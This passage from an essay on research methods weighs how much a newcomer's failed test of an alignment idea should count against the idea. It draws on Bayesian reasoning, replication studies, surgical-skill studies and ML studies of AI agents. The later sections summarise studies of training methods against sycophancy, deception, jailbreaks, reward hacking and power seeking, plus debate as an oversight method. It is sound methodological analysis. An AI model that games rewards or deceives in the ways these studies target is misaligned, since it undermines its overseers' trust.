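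Later results were better. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge got 65.7% of hard questions right after a debate between trained models and 56.7% after a single model argued for one answer. The judge got 62.0% right after two models argued separately, so more than half of the gain did not need a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may give one reason for the mixed record. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticized it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was about as bad as the judge at telling right solutions from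 wrong ones and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. A researcher who had tried debate only with critics like these could have repeated the experiment with twenty sets of problems and found no benefit each time.

Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they present this explanation as a hypothesis. It doesn't overturn the 2022 results, because those were about people reading arguments written by other people.

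### When a newcomer's test succeeds

The likelihood ratio of a success is sensitivity divided by the false-success rate. For the newcomers this is 0.25/0.05 = 5, which raises confidence from 20% to 56%. A success by an experienced team has a ratio of 14, which raises confidence from 20% to 78%. So a newcomer's success is much more informative than a newcomer's failure, provided the false-success rate is as low as 0.05.

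The false-success rate may well be higher for someone new to research, who is more likely to report only the best of six training runs, or to miss that the trained model has become less sycophantic only because it now disagrees with everybody. If inexperience raises the rate to 0.15, a success raises confidence in the idea to just 29%. Confidence after a failure hardly changes, at 18% instead of 16%.

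Experienced researchers make these mistakes too. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda estimates in *My research process* that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not skeptical enough. He writes that a common reason for dismissing a paper is that nobody tested a simple, boring explanation that fits the results. A funder who makes allowances for inexperience when a newcomer's project fails should therefore also be more suspicious when one succeeds.

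### If most new ideas are bad

One objection is that most new ideas are bad, so it makes little difference who tested them. If confidence in an idea starts at 5%, a failure by a newcomer lowers it to 4.0%, and a failure by an experienced team lowers it to 1.6%. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, compared with about nine when confidence starts at 20%.

For some decisions the objection is right. A funder that only backs ideas with at least a 10% chance of being good will turn this one down either way, so it has no reason to look into how good the team was.

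But the ratios do not depend on how likely the idea was initially, and 4.0% is still more than twice 1.6%. That difference matters to anyone choosing among many long shots. AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, says that each approach may have only a small chance of being the one that matters, but that trying enough of them makes it much more likely that one will work. Suppose newcomers test 100 ideas, five of them good. About 94 fail, including 3.75 of the good ones on average. Someone who used the experienced team's figure would expect only about 1.5 good ideas among the failures. Three quarters of the good ideas end up among the failures that everybody ignores, although whether those failures are worth searching depends on the resources a second test needs and how valuable a good idea is.

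Low starting confidence is a bigger problem for interpreting successes. The same 100 tests produce about six successes, of which only 1.25, or 21%, come from good ideas. With a false-success rate of 0.15, the share is 8%.

### If nobody knows the probabilities

A more serious objection is that all these numbers are made up. Strevens gives a strong version of it with the example of an expedition that looks for fossils of an intermediate form between two species. Everyone agrees that finding nothing counts against the form's existence. How much it counts depends on how likely the expedition was to find a fossil if the form did exist, which depends on the animal's habits, its environment and many other things that scientists disagree about. Strevens argues that agreeing that the evidence counts against the form is worthless without some agreement on how much, because nobody can tell whether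 the animal never existed or the expedition didn't look hard enough.

A mentor and a funder might disagree about the exact values for tone balancing and still agree on which team's failure should lower confidence more. Suppose the newcomers' sensitivity is between 0.1 and 0.4, the experienced team's is between 0.5 and 0.9, and each team's false-success rate is between 0.01 and 0.1. Starting from 20% confidence in the idea, a newcomer's failure leaves between 13% and 20%, and an experienced team's failure leaves between 2% and 12%. These ranges don't overlap, so the experienced team's failure should lower confidence more whichever of these values are right. This depends on experienced teams being better at testing the idea. If the newcomers' sensitivity could be as high as 0.6, the ranges would overlap and the comparison would no longer be safe.

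It is far less certain how much to update after a newcomer's success than after a failure. Over the same ranges, a success could leave confidence anywhere from 20% to 91%. In Strevens's example, the update after a success is the more certain one. Nobody can dig up a fossil of an animal that never existed, so finding one proves the animal existed, even if nobody knows how likely the find was. An alignment experiment can easily appear to succeed when the idea is bad, and the strength of a success as evidence depends heavily on how often that happens.

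There is also a limit that holds for any starting confidence and any false-success rate. Bayes' theorem for a failure can be written as:

confidence after = confidence before × (1 − sensitivity) / probability of failing

The probability of failing can't be more than 1, so the confidence left after a failure is at least the original confidence times (1 − sensitivity). A failure therefore can't justify losing a larger fraction of one's confidence than the team's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is 0.25, that is at most a quarter. Anyone whose confidence in tone balancing drops from 20% to 2% because of the fellow's result is assuming that someone one year out of a mathematics degree, with ten weeks and a small model, had at least a 90% chance of getting a good idea to work.

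## Evidence from other sciences on whether experience changes results

A newcomer's failure is weaker evidence against an idea than a veteran's only if veterans more often get good ideas to work. In projects where many teams repeated the same published experiments, psychologists found little sign that experience helps. Studies of surgeons, however, have found large differences between experienced and inexperienced surgeons.

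### Replications in psychology

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Of the 97 that had originally found an effect, 36 found an effect again. The teams repeating the studies ranged from people with no publications to people with about 200, so if inexperience causes failures, the less published teams should have found smaller effects.

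Bench, Rivera and colleagues (2016), in *Does expertise matter in replication*, counted the publications of each replication team's first and senior authors. The 45 teams with ten or more publications found an average correlation of 0.25, and the 52 teams with fewer found 0.14. But the more published teams had also picked studies with larger original effects, 0.44 on average compared with 0.34. Both groups therefore found effects about 0.2 below the original results, and the experienced teams' advantage was no longer significant once Bench and colleagues controlled for the original effect size. These real data show the same confounding as the 40-idea portfolio, since the more experienced teams were working on stronger findings.

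The analysis also provides some evidence about selection. Bench and colleagues suspect that experienced researchers are better at telling which findings are robust. Mentors in alignment may be similarly good at telling which ideas to keep. The analysis can't rule out that experience also helps a little with carrying out a study, because the sample was small and the original and repeated effects were strongly correlated.

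In a better comparison, many teams test the same idea. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, found 100 such tests in the first five Registered Replication Reports. In these projects, many laboratories follow one protocol, approved in advance by the original researchers or by people who share their views.

| Claimed effect | Labs | Replicated? | Larger effect in labs with a higher h-index? |
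|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a face in words makes it harder to recognize (verbal overshadowing) | 23 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Thinking about commitment makes people more forgiving of a partner | 16 | No | No clear difference |
| Holding a pencil in the mouth so as to smile makes cartoons funnier | 17 | No | No clear difference |
| A demanding mental task makes people worse at the next one (ego depletion) | 23 | No | No, smaller |
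| People who have to decide quickly give more to a shared pot | 21 | No | No clear difference |

Protzko and Schooler measured each team's experience by the highest h-index among its members, which ranged from 0 to 54 with a median of 4. An h-index of 10 means that ten of a researcher's papers have at least ten citations each. They pooled the first four projects and left out the fifth because it used a different scale. Each extra point of h-index changed the effect by −0.0002 standard deviations, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.005 to 0.005. By that interval, a lab with ten more points would find an effect at most 0.05 standard deviations larger or smaller.

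This is the most direct evidence against the premise, but it is weaker than the 100 replications suggest. Four of the five effects did not replicate. If those effects don't exist, skill can't help anyone find them, so the 77 replications that looked for them provide evidence only about false-success rates, not sensitivity. In the ego depletion project, less experienced labs found larger effects. That would fit a higher false-success rate among newcomers, although the pattern disappeared when Protzko and Schooler used the average h-index of each lab's authors instead of the highest.

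The remaining 23 labs tested verbal overshadowing. Here too the highest h-index made no clear difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a strengthening of 0.14 standard deviations for every ten extra points. The average h-index gave a slope of −0.013 (p = 0.035), which Protzko and Schooler describe as no support for the value of experience. But verbal overshadowing is a negative effect, so under the sign convention they use for the pooled analysis, a negative slope would mean that more experienced labs found a *stronger* effect. They warn that the result may be a fluke, which seems right under either reading of the sign.

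The h-index is also a crude measure of skill at running experiments. It varies by field, counts self-citations, and gives a co-author who only supplied materials as much credit as the one who did the work. The most cited person in a lab may have no contact with participants. Protzko and Schooler chose it partly because a defender of the skill explanation had proposed it, and they worried that people would otherwise keep redefining expertise after each negative result.

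An error in the protocol made a much clearer difference. Verbal overshadowing at first failed to replicate. While 31 labs were collecting data, the organizers discovered that the approved protocol had the timing wrong. When labs repeated the study with the correct timing, the effect appeared. All the labs had shared the same error, so adding more experienced labs would not have fixed it unless one of them had noticed the timing.

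### Expert advice and student replications

Experts may be most useful when they design the protocol. Eleven of the Open Science Collaboration's replications used final designs that did not address concerns the original researchers had raised, and only one of the eleven succeeded. Critics blamed the unresolved concerns for the failures.

In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) revised ten of these protocols and had experts, often the original researchers, formally review them. For example, a study of racial attitudes used Italian materials in Italy under the old protocol and English materials in the United States under the new one. Ebersole and colleagues then ran both versions of each study, with 13,955 participants at 59 sites in total.

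The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. Two of the ten revised protocols gave a statistically significant effect and none of the old ones did, but on average the revisions raised the correlation by 0.014 at most. In one study the correlation rose noticeably after the revision, from 0.02 to 0.09. In the study of racial attitudes it moved in the wrong direction, from 0.05 to −0.16.

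Expert advice did not make these findings replicate. It might still help with others, because, as Ebersole and colleagues point out, an effect has to be replicable under some conditions before anyone can test what makes it easier to replicate. The old protocols had also been informally reviewed, so the study compared careful work with slightly more careful work. In the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due*, co-author Hans IJzerman said that the results "do not suggest that expertise is irrelevant".

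Students offer a closer parallel to newcomers in alignment. *Eleven years of student replication projects provide evidence on the correlates of replicability in psychology* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) reports 176 replications from a graduate methods course, 49% of which were judged successful. Ebersole and colleagues list seven earlier projects, run mostly by established researchers, with success rates from 30% to 78%. The students replicated different studies, so these rates don't fairly compare students with established researchers.

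But even without any comparison, the 49% success rate implies that the students' average sensitivity must have been at least 0.49, unless false successes were very common, and higher if some of the original effects were false. With a sensitivity of 0.25, no more than about a quarter of their replications could have succeeded, even if every original effect was real. Beginners who can follow a published method are evidently much better at finding real effects than the newcomers in the 40-idea portfolio.

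### Surgery

Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons rated each video without knowing whose it was. Birkmeyer and colleagues compared the ratings with the results of 10,343 patients, adjusting for the patients' risks. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. The death rates were 0.26% and 0.05%, respectively.

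Later studies show that the advantage is quite specific. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* and *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* used ratings of bypass operations to predict other results. *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy to Determine Optimal Operative Technique* used videos of sleeve gastrectomy, a different weight-loss operation.

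| Operation rated on video | Result | Highest-rated quarter | Lowest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Complications after bypass | 5.2% | 14.5% |
| Bypass | Excess weight lost one year after bypass | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Bypass | Complications after sleeve gastrectomy | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Sleeve gastrectomy | Surgical complications after sleeve gastrectomy | 1.54% | 2.75% |

Skill at one operation did not predict fewer complications in the other, and it made no difference to how much weight patients lost. A test of whether a bypass makes people lose weight would have worked as well with the lowest-rated surgeons as with the best, although using the lowest-rated surgeons would have hurt more patients.

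A surgeon's experience affects whether prostate cancer returns after surgery. In *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*, Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007) followed 7,765 patients of 72 surgeons. The predicted chance that the cancer would return within five years was 17.9% for patients whose surgeon had done the operation 10 times before, and 10.7% for patients whose surgeon had done it 250 times.

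Vickers, Savage and colleagues (2009), in *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy*, repeated the analysis for keyhole surgery. The risk was 17% after 10 operations, 16% after 250 and 9% after 750. Talented surgeons may do more operations, which would produce a similar curve even if nobody improved. To check this, the researchers looked only at the surgeons who had done at least 250, and found that these surgeons improved with practice. There were only five of them, and neither study assigned patients to surgeons at random, but both adjusted for the severity of the cancer.

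The keyhole study also found that experience with open surgery can make a surgeon's keyhole results worse. For surgeons who had done 100 keyhole operations, the predicted risk was 7.8% if they had never done the open version and 20.1% if they had. The researchers suggest that surgeons used to open operations may misread what they see through the camera.

Not every study finds a link between skill and results. In *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes in Complex Robotic Upper Gastrointestinal and Hepatopancreatobiliary Surgery* (2026), skill scores based on video did not predict how 164 patients fared after surgery. But the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.86 on a scale from 5 to 25, so there was hardly any difference in skill to detect.

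None of these gaps is as wide as the one assumed in the 40-idea portfolio. Even the lowest-rated bypass surgeons avoided complications 85.5% of the time. But they were all qualified surgeons, while the nearest equivalent to the tone-balancing fellow would be a medical student, and hospitals don't collect data on bypass operations performed by medical students.

### Trials that match surgeons to techniques

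In an ordinary surgical trial, each surgeon performs both operations being compared. If most of the surgeons have had more practice with one operation, the other will look worse than it is. The protocol for a trial of two shoulder operations, *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, calls this differential expertise. It describes avoiding the problem by randomizing patients between surgeons who each specialize in one of the operations.

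*A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 expertise-based trials in surgery, psychotherapy and other fields. In this design, practitioners competent in each treatment deliver it, but each treatment has its own group of practitioners, so a difference in results could again come from the people. Eight of the trials reduced this problem by assigning practitioners to treatments at random. Only two adjusted their analysis because patients of the same practitioner tend to have similar results.

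Defining who counts as an expert is also difficult in trials. Only 12 of the 43 gave criteria for both treatments. The number of operations performed is an obvious criterion, but one interviewee in *Surgeons' and methodologists' perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* said that "some people get very good after 10, and other people it takes 40".

This problem is harder in alignment because nobody can be an expert in an untried idea. The closest to a specialist in tone balancing would be someone who has often trained models on specially written conversations. Comparing a newcomer's first attempt at tone balancing with an established method that people have tuned for years would be a clear case of differential expertise.

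### The dispute over missing skill

Psychologists have argued for years about whether failed replications reflect a lack of skill. Protzko and Schooler quote a defender of the skill explanation, who wrote that "it is much easier to be a successful nonreplicator" than to produce a new result reliably. This argument has some merit, since most ways of botching an experiment produce no effect. Two experimenters can also read the same script and differ in how sincere they sound, which may matter if the experiment depends on participants believing them.

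*A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* offers some evidence from the Open Science Collaboration's data that experience changes results. The organizers had rated in advance how much expertise each replication would need. Among those rated as needing a moderate amount or more, most results were close to zero and a few were medium or large. The other replications did not show this split. It could have arisen because some replicators lacked the necessary skill, or because effects that supposedly take great skill to find tend not to exist.

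Lakens (2016) accepts that incompetence can ruin an experiment, but can't see how the experimenter's expertise would have a large influence when participants sit in a cubicle and a computer program guides them through everything.

Protzko and Schooler also argue that if the shared protocols and the editors' help made the novices competent experimenters, the novices' failures count as evidence against the effects. If the help didn't make them competent, the experienced labs should have found the effects that the novices missed, but they didn't.

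People can always reply that even the experienced labs lacked the particular skill required. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins called the resulting circle the *experimenter's regress*. Collins had studied the case of Joseph Weber, a physicist who reported detecting gravitational waves in 1969. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To judge whether those detectors were good enough, physicists needed to know whether there were waves of that strength to detect, which was what they disagreed about.

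If success is the only accepted proof of a team's competence, then every team that fails is judged incompetent and no failure can count against an idea. In Bayesian terms, this means setting the likelihood ratio of every failure to 1 after seeing the result. Doing this while still counting successes in the idea's favor violates Strevens's risk principle. Protzko and Schooler raise the same worry about ego depletion, arguing that if only experts can replicate it, there must be some way to recognize an expert other than by a successful replication.

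The solution is to judge competence by something other than the result in dispute. Weber's critics fed artificial pulses into detectors to see whether the detectors would register them. Collins fairly objected that this assumes real waves act on a detector as the pulses do, but such an assumption is much easier to argue about than what counts as "competent". Birkmeyer and colleagues avoided the problem by having surgeons rate each other's technique on video. A reviewer could likewise read the code and conversations from the tone-balancing project without knowing whether sycophancy fell.

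### How much the protocol leaves open

Experience most likely matters so much more in surgery because the protocol leaves more for the surgeon to decide. A replication lab receives the materials, the procedure and the planned analysis, so a veteran has few chances to outperform a beginner. A description of an operation can't specify every movement of the surgeon's hands. A letter about Birkmeyer and colleagues' study, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), pointed out that the technique for a bypass is fairly standard and expressed doubt that the finding would extend to other operations. But if skill makes a difference even in a standard operation, a standard procedure evidently still leaves a lot to the person carrying it out.

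In laboratory science, results often depend partly on the researcher's experience. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* set out to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50. The work involved designing full protocols, getting advice from the original researchers and obtaining their materials. In an earlier study of British laboratories building a new kind of laser, Collins found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

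This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it by giving the same researchers protocols of varying detail. The two fields also differ in another way, since most of the psychology effects may not have been real, whereas the operations clearly have an effect.

A first test of an alignment idea has no protocol. The mentor's proposal for tone balancing is only a few sentences long, so the fellow has to decide what a confident speaker sounds like, how many conversations to write, how long to train, and how to tell whether the training worked. This leaves even more to individual judgment than surgery does, so experience should matter a good deal.

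A short alignment project also resembles Lakens's example of a computer in a cubicle, because once the code exists, it runs the same way whoever starts it. A surgeon needs manual skill for every patient, but a research fellow who is given a working training script and a reliable measure of sycophancy gets much of the benefit of someone else's experience. The gap between newcomers and veterans should therefore be widest when a project starts from a one-paragraph description of an idea, and much narrower when it changes one part of an experiment that already works.

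The surgical evidence also suggests that experience has to be in similar work to improve results. A researcher with hundreds of citations for theoretical work may be no better at tone balancing than the fellow, and might be worse than a junior engineer who has trained twenty small models on conversations like these.

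## Machine-learning studies that separate ideas from those who carry them out

Nobody appears to have given the same alignment idea to both newcomers and experts and compared the results. Of the machine-learning studies that come closest, one compares beginners with experienced people but doesn't test a new idea, and most of the others use AI agents in place of people. An agent here is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and acts on the results with little human help. Agents are cheap enough for researchers to repeat a test dozens of times, which is rarely possible with people.

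### Beginners and experts tuning the same network

*Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) asked 31 people to train an image classifier. Everyone had the same network, images, hardware and random seed, and at most 120 minutes. Participants could change only the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts. Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, 12 had less than nine months and 11 had more.

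The more experienced participants trained more accurate classifiers in fewer attempts. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60. Beginners tended to start by changing optional settings, often by guesswork, while most of the others started with the default values. Everyone who started with the defaults ended with an accuracy above 50%. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from starting with the defaults, a habit that a mentor could teach quickly.

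Everyone had the same time and compute, so those resources can't explain the gap. In the formula for sensitivity, *w* is the probability that a team gets a test to work at all. The task comes close to measuring this, since the network was already known to be capable of the task and the participants only had to make it perform.

The gap between beginners and experts in this study may be wider than the one between fellows and their mentors. Anand and colleagues recruited the beginners from other fields through posters and email lists, whereas many fellows have trained a model before. The study counted people with more than nine months of experience as experts, so many fellows would qualify. It also covers a single task, and two hours of tuning is a small part of a research project.

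Even the experts' results differed by up to five percentage points of accuracy, so a new method that adds two points could easily look useless or impressive depending on which expert ran it. Anand and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the baseline with as much effort as the new method. A newcomer who spends eight weeks tuning a new method and an afternoon on the baseline is likely to find an improvement that isn't real.

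### Two agents and 66 ideas

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) reports a small crossed design in which two implementers tested the same ideas. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 proposed 66 changes to working solutions for three prediction tasks, and each model implemented both its own ideas and the other's. A typical idea from the study's main data set was to add a second predictive model and average its predictions with the first model's.

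For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two implementations scored within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, based on the spread of outcomes on that task. For 25 ideas, the scores were identical. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result whichever model implemented them.

The few large differences had two main causes. Some ideas were open-ended. If an idea is to use additional data but doesn't say which, two implementers will run different experiments under the same name. In other cases one implementation broke, and anyone who saw only that run would have recorded a failed idea. For example, a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and submitted a trivial prediction.

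This agreement probably understates how much the implementer matters. Most ideas in the main data set changed the score only slightly, and two implementations of an idea that does almost nothing will nearly always agree. Both models also program competently and started from code that already worked. A fellow who has to build the whole experiment has many more chances to make mistakes.

The two models differed much more in how well they could judge ideas in advance. When Bansal and colleagues asked them to predict how much each idea in the main data set would change the score, the outcomes explained 41% of the variation in Fable 5.1's predictions and 13% of the variation in Kimi K3's. Bench and colleagues similarly suspected that experience helps psychologists choose which findings to test more than it helps them run the tests.

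### Many programs for one idea

The same implementer can also get different results from the same idea. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote each idea on a card that specified how it should work and listed the choices left open. They had AI models write several independent programs from each card. In total, the models made 3,048 attempts to improve a standard classifier on 31 tasks. The ideas were ordinary, such as stopping training early or removing uninformative features.

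The accuracy of programs written from the same card had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. In one typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on 160 test examples, so the best program got two more examples right than the worst.

One point is a small spread, but the ideas improved scores by even less. For each task, Ning and colleagues selected the idea whose first five programs had the best average score, then tested twelve new programs for that idea. The new programs beat the baseline by an average of 0.10 points when the agents worked under tight limits and 0.35 points when they had more freedom. If an idea's programs beat the baseline by 0.35 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point, about 36% of them will do worse than the baseline, so a researcher who wrote only one would have a good chance of rejecting a useful idea.

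The winning programs also made the ideas look better than they were. The best program for each selected idea beat the baseline by 0.48 points under tight limits and by 0.80 with more freedom. So more than half of its advantage was specific to that program, and someone reimplementing the idea should not expect to reproduce that part. But a few tasks account for most of this difference, which was at most 0.03 points on the median task.

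Rerunning a program with new random seeds would have missed most of this variation, so a researcher would have to write another program to see it. Between 69% and 83% of the programs that completed all their runs had exactly the same accuracy with each of three seeds. The differences between programs from the same card were still real, since a program that did better than the others on one part of the data also tended to do better on another part, with a correlation of about 0.6.

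Ning and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether judging each idea by several programs leads to better choices. They planned four tests, comparing one program with the average of five, and the best of three programs with their average. None found a clear difference (adjusted p-values of at least 0.56). This is weak evidence that one program is enough, because every rule chose equally good ideas on seven of the 18 tasks under tight limits and on ten with more freedom. With more freedom, relying on one program did 0.14 points worse than averaging five (95% interval −0.01 to 0.31).

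Some programs finished running but did not work properly. Ning and colleagues reran eight that used a support vector machine, a type of classifier. Seven had a limit of 300 training steps, and all seven produced warnings that the training had not converged. One of them got only 169 of 988 test examples right. A table of results would show its score but not that training had stopped too early.

All the programs in the largest batch came from one family of AI models, so none of this variation reflects experience. It belongs to the chance term in the sum of idea, team, fit and chance, and any differences between teams would add further variation.

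### Gains that need an insight

Repeating an attempt matters more when success depends on noticing something. For Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, agents had twelve hours and eight processors to improve the best published model on a scientific task. Nobody gave them an idea to test. On six tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 four separate times under the same conditions. Three of the tasks show the contrast:

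| Task | Improvement in each run | Main source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the activity of DNA sequences | 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4%, 6.2% | Routine engineering |
| Finding features in images of Mars | 46.4%, 45.1%, 47.6%, 44.3% | A stronger standard network |
| Predicting power flows in an electricity grid | 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5%, 29.4% | A new training objective, found in two runs |

Routine engineering gave nearly the same result every time. On the power-grid task, the larger gains required a change that wasn't obvious, training the model directly on a version of the physical error that the benchmark measures. The agent thought of this in two of its four runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The other two runs still improved the model by about 30%, so whether they count as failures depends on the threshold for success.

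When Zhong and colleagues let the agent change only the hyperparameters, it improved the power-grid model by just 4.6%. A newcomer who adjusts only the settings of existing code could work carefully for weeks and miss most of the possible improvement.

Zhong and colleagues gave the agents three short documents that told them to read the literature before starting, try ambitious ideas first and check every hour whether they had drifted into small adjustments. With the same model and budget, Claude Opus's average improvement across 20 benchmarks rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and it did better on 18 of them. Good mentors give similar advice, so guidance may explain some of what looks like an effect of experience.

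Extra time helped less reliably. In a three-day run on forecasting the carbon stored in forests, OpenAI's Codex agent cut the error on its validation data by 37%, but its error on unseen test data was 25% higher than the baseline's.

### Precise and open-ended ideas

These results fit the pattern in psychology and surgery, where experience seemed to matter more when the protocol left more decisions to the person following it. Two competent researchers will get much the same result from the instruction "train for 20 passes at this learning rate", but may get very different results from "use more data". Tone balancing, as the mentor proposed it, is closer to "use more data".

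The mentor could make the idea precise by specifying 4,000 conversations, a learning rate, a training script and a benchmark. Two fellows who followed those instructions would probably get similar results, and their experience would matter less. But a failure would then be evidence only against that version of the idea. If 4,000 conversations are too few, every careful fellow will find no effect, and their agreement will look like strong evidence against the idea itself. The 25 identical scores in Bansal and colleagues' study show that implementers can agree perfectly, but not that the settings were right.

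### Assigning ideas at random

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. Human researchers had come up with 19 of the ideas, and a language model had generated the other 24. Each participant had three months and spent 103 hours on average, about as long as many SPAR mentees spend on a project. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from.

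Participants chose the topics they were willing to work on, and Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant an idea from those topics. A strong researcher was therefore no more likely to get a human idea than an AI one, which removes the confounding in the 40-idea portfolio. Differences between researchers could still favor one group of ideas, but only by chance.

Before the projects began, reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After the projects, the human ideas still averaged 4.8, while the AI ideas had dropped to 4.1, a significantly worse change. The final gap between the groups is significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer, because all the reviews of a project reflect the same researcher's work.

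Random assignment makes it fair to compare group averages, but the study gives much weaker evidence about any single idea, since only one person carried out each one. An AI idea that scored 2 for effectiveness could have been a poor idea or a good one assigned to somebody who struggled with it.

The two groups also differed in some ways by chance. The researchers who carried out the AI ideas had a median of 11 papers and spent an average of 94 hours, compared with 5 papers and 113 hours for the other group. Reviewers rated the two groups nearly the same on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, so these differences may not have mattered much.

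Random assignment also kept more experienced researchers from picking the better ideas, so it is possible to test whether they got better results. With 43 projects, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.42 between experience and results. It would probably detect an effect as strong as the one Anand and colleagues found, but could easily miss a moderate one. The participants had written about 15 papers each on average, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about people doing their first project.

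Si and colleagues stopped and excluded one project because its idea was too vague for the participant to carry out without inventing much of the method. This was sensible, because the result would have reflected the participant's ideas as well as the assigned one. However, it means we can learn little from the study about very open-ended ideas, where the choice of researcher probably matters most.

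Expert ratings given before the projects mostly predicted the final scores poorly. The AI ideas that reviewers initially found more exciting even tended to score lower on excitement afterwards. This is a warning to funders who base their initial confidence in an idea on a mentor's enthusiasm. But the ratings may have been better than they look, because the final scores also depend on how well each researcher did the work. That variation would weaken the correlation even if reviewers had judged every idea perfectly.

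Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to separate ideas from execution without running new projects. Language models rated the ideas and the execution of 912 economics papers written by AI and 41 written by people. Li attributed 71% of the gap in quality to ideas and 29% to execution. No second team tried any of the ideas, so these figures describe ratings of finished papers and can't show how an idea would have turned out if another team had carried it out. The human papers also came from leading journals, which reject most submissions, while the AI papers went through no such selection.

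### Thirty alignment ideas with one implementer

The August 2026 Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* comes closest to testing alignment ideas on equal terms. Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 proposed training methods from 28 researchers, all of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on a relevant problem. The 28 researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas addressed seven problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests).

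Chen and colleagues implemented every idea themselves, trained a small open model with three random seeds, and scored all the ideas for a given problem on the same benchmarks. Because the same team tested every idea, one idea can't outscore another just because a stronger team implemented it, although an idea can still suit the team unusually well or badly. The study's weakness is that nobody could revise an idea after seeing its first result.

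The scoring was also strict. A method's score is the geometric mean, over three to five benchmarks, of the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that it closes. The score is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve or if the method clearly damages the model's general abilities. At least ten of the 30 ideas scored zero. Chen and colleagues' figures imply that these include all five ideas for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), all four for social bias, and the only one for power seeking. The power-seeking idea closed 23% of the gap but failed the check on general abilities.

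A score of zero on a first attempt could easily come from poor settings. One researcher, proposing a way to reduce deception, described the settings as starting values to tune and warned that "a too-small update scores zero just like a broken one". The proposal included a check that would continue the training if the first attempt barely changed the model. Without such a check, an idea could score zero because the learning rate was too low.

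Chen and colleagues also had teams of five agents search for their own methods, building on earlier results with each attempt. The search times give a rough way to judge how much the human ideas' zero scores mean. For social bias, the agents needed 6.7 hours to find any method that scored above zero, so it isn't surprising that four untuned human ideas scored zero. For reward hacking, the agents found one almost immediately. The five zeros there are stronger evidence against the ideas, because a first attempt at that problem could evidently succeed.

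In their final results, the agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. But the agents tried roughly 150 to 220 methods for each problem, while each human idea had one attempt, and taking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the agents' results. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison of people and agents.

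They also used each human idea to start a new agent run. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but could switch to a different method after giving the original a fair try. On average, these 30 runs, including those that began with ideas that had scored zero, did about as well as 30 runs in which agents chose their own starting point.

Chen and colleagues report averages over runs and don't follow individual ideas, so their results don't show whether those ideas only needed more work. A run could have ended well because the agent rescued the idea or because it dropped it. A separate experiment on jailbreaks suggests that agents often drop them. Teams that received five different human ideas tried a wider variety of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and most of their later attempts used the same type of method. A run in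 which the agent drops the original idea leaves it largely untested, as does the fellow who changes subject in week four.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues, on sycophancy, bears directly on tone balancing. Agents could choose any training data but could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. After more than 150 attempts, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. The best method closed 18.7% when agents could also use self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of a version of itself, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions.

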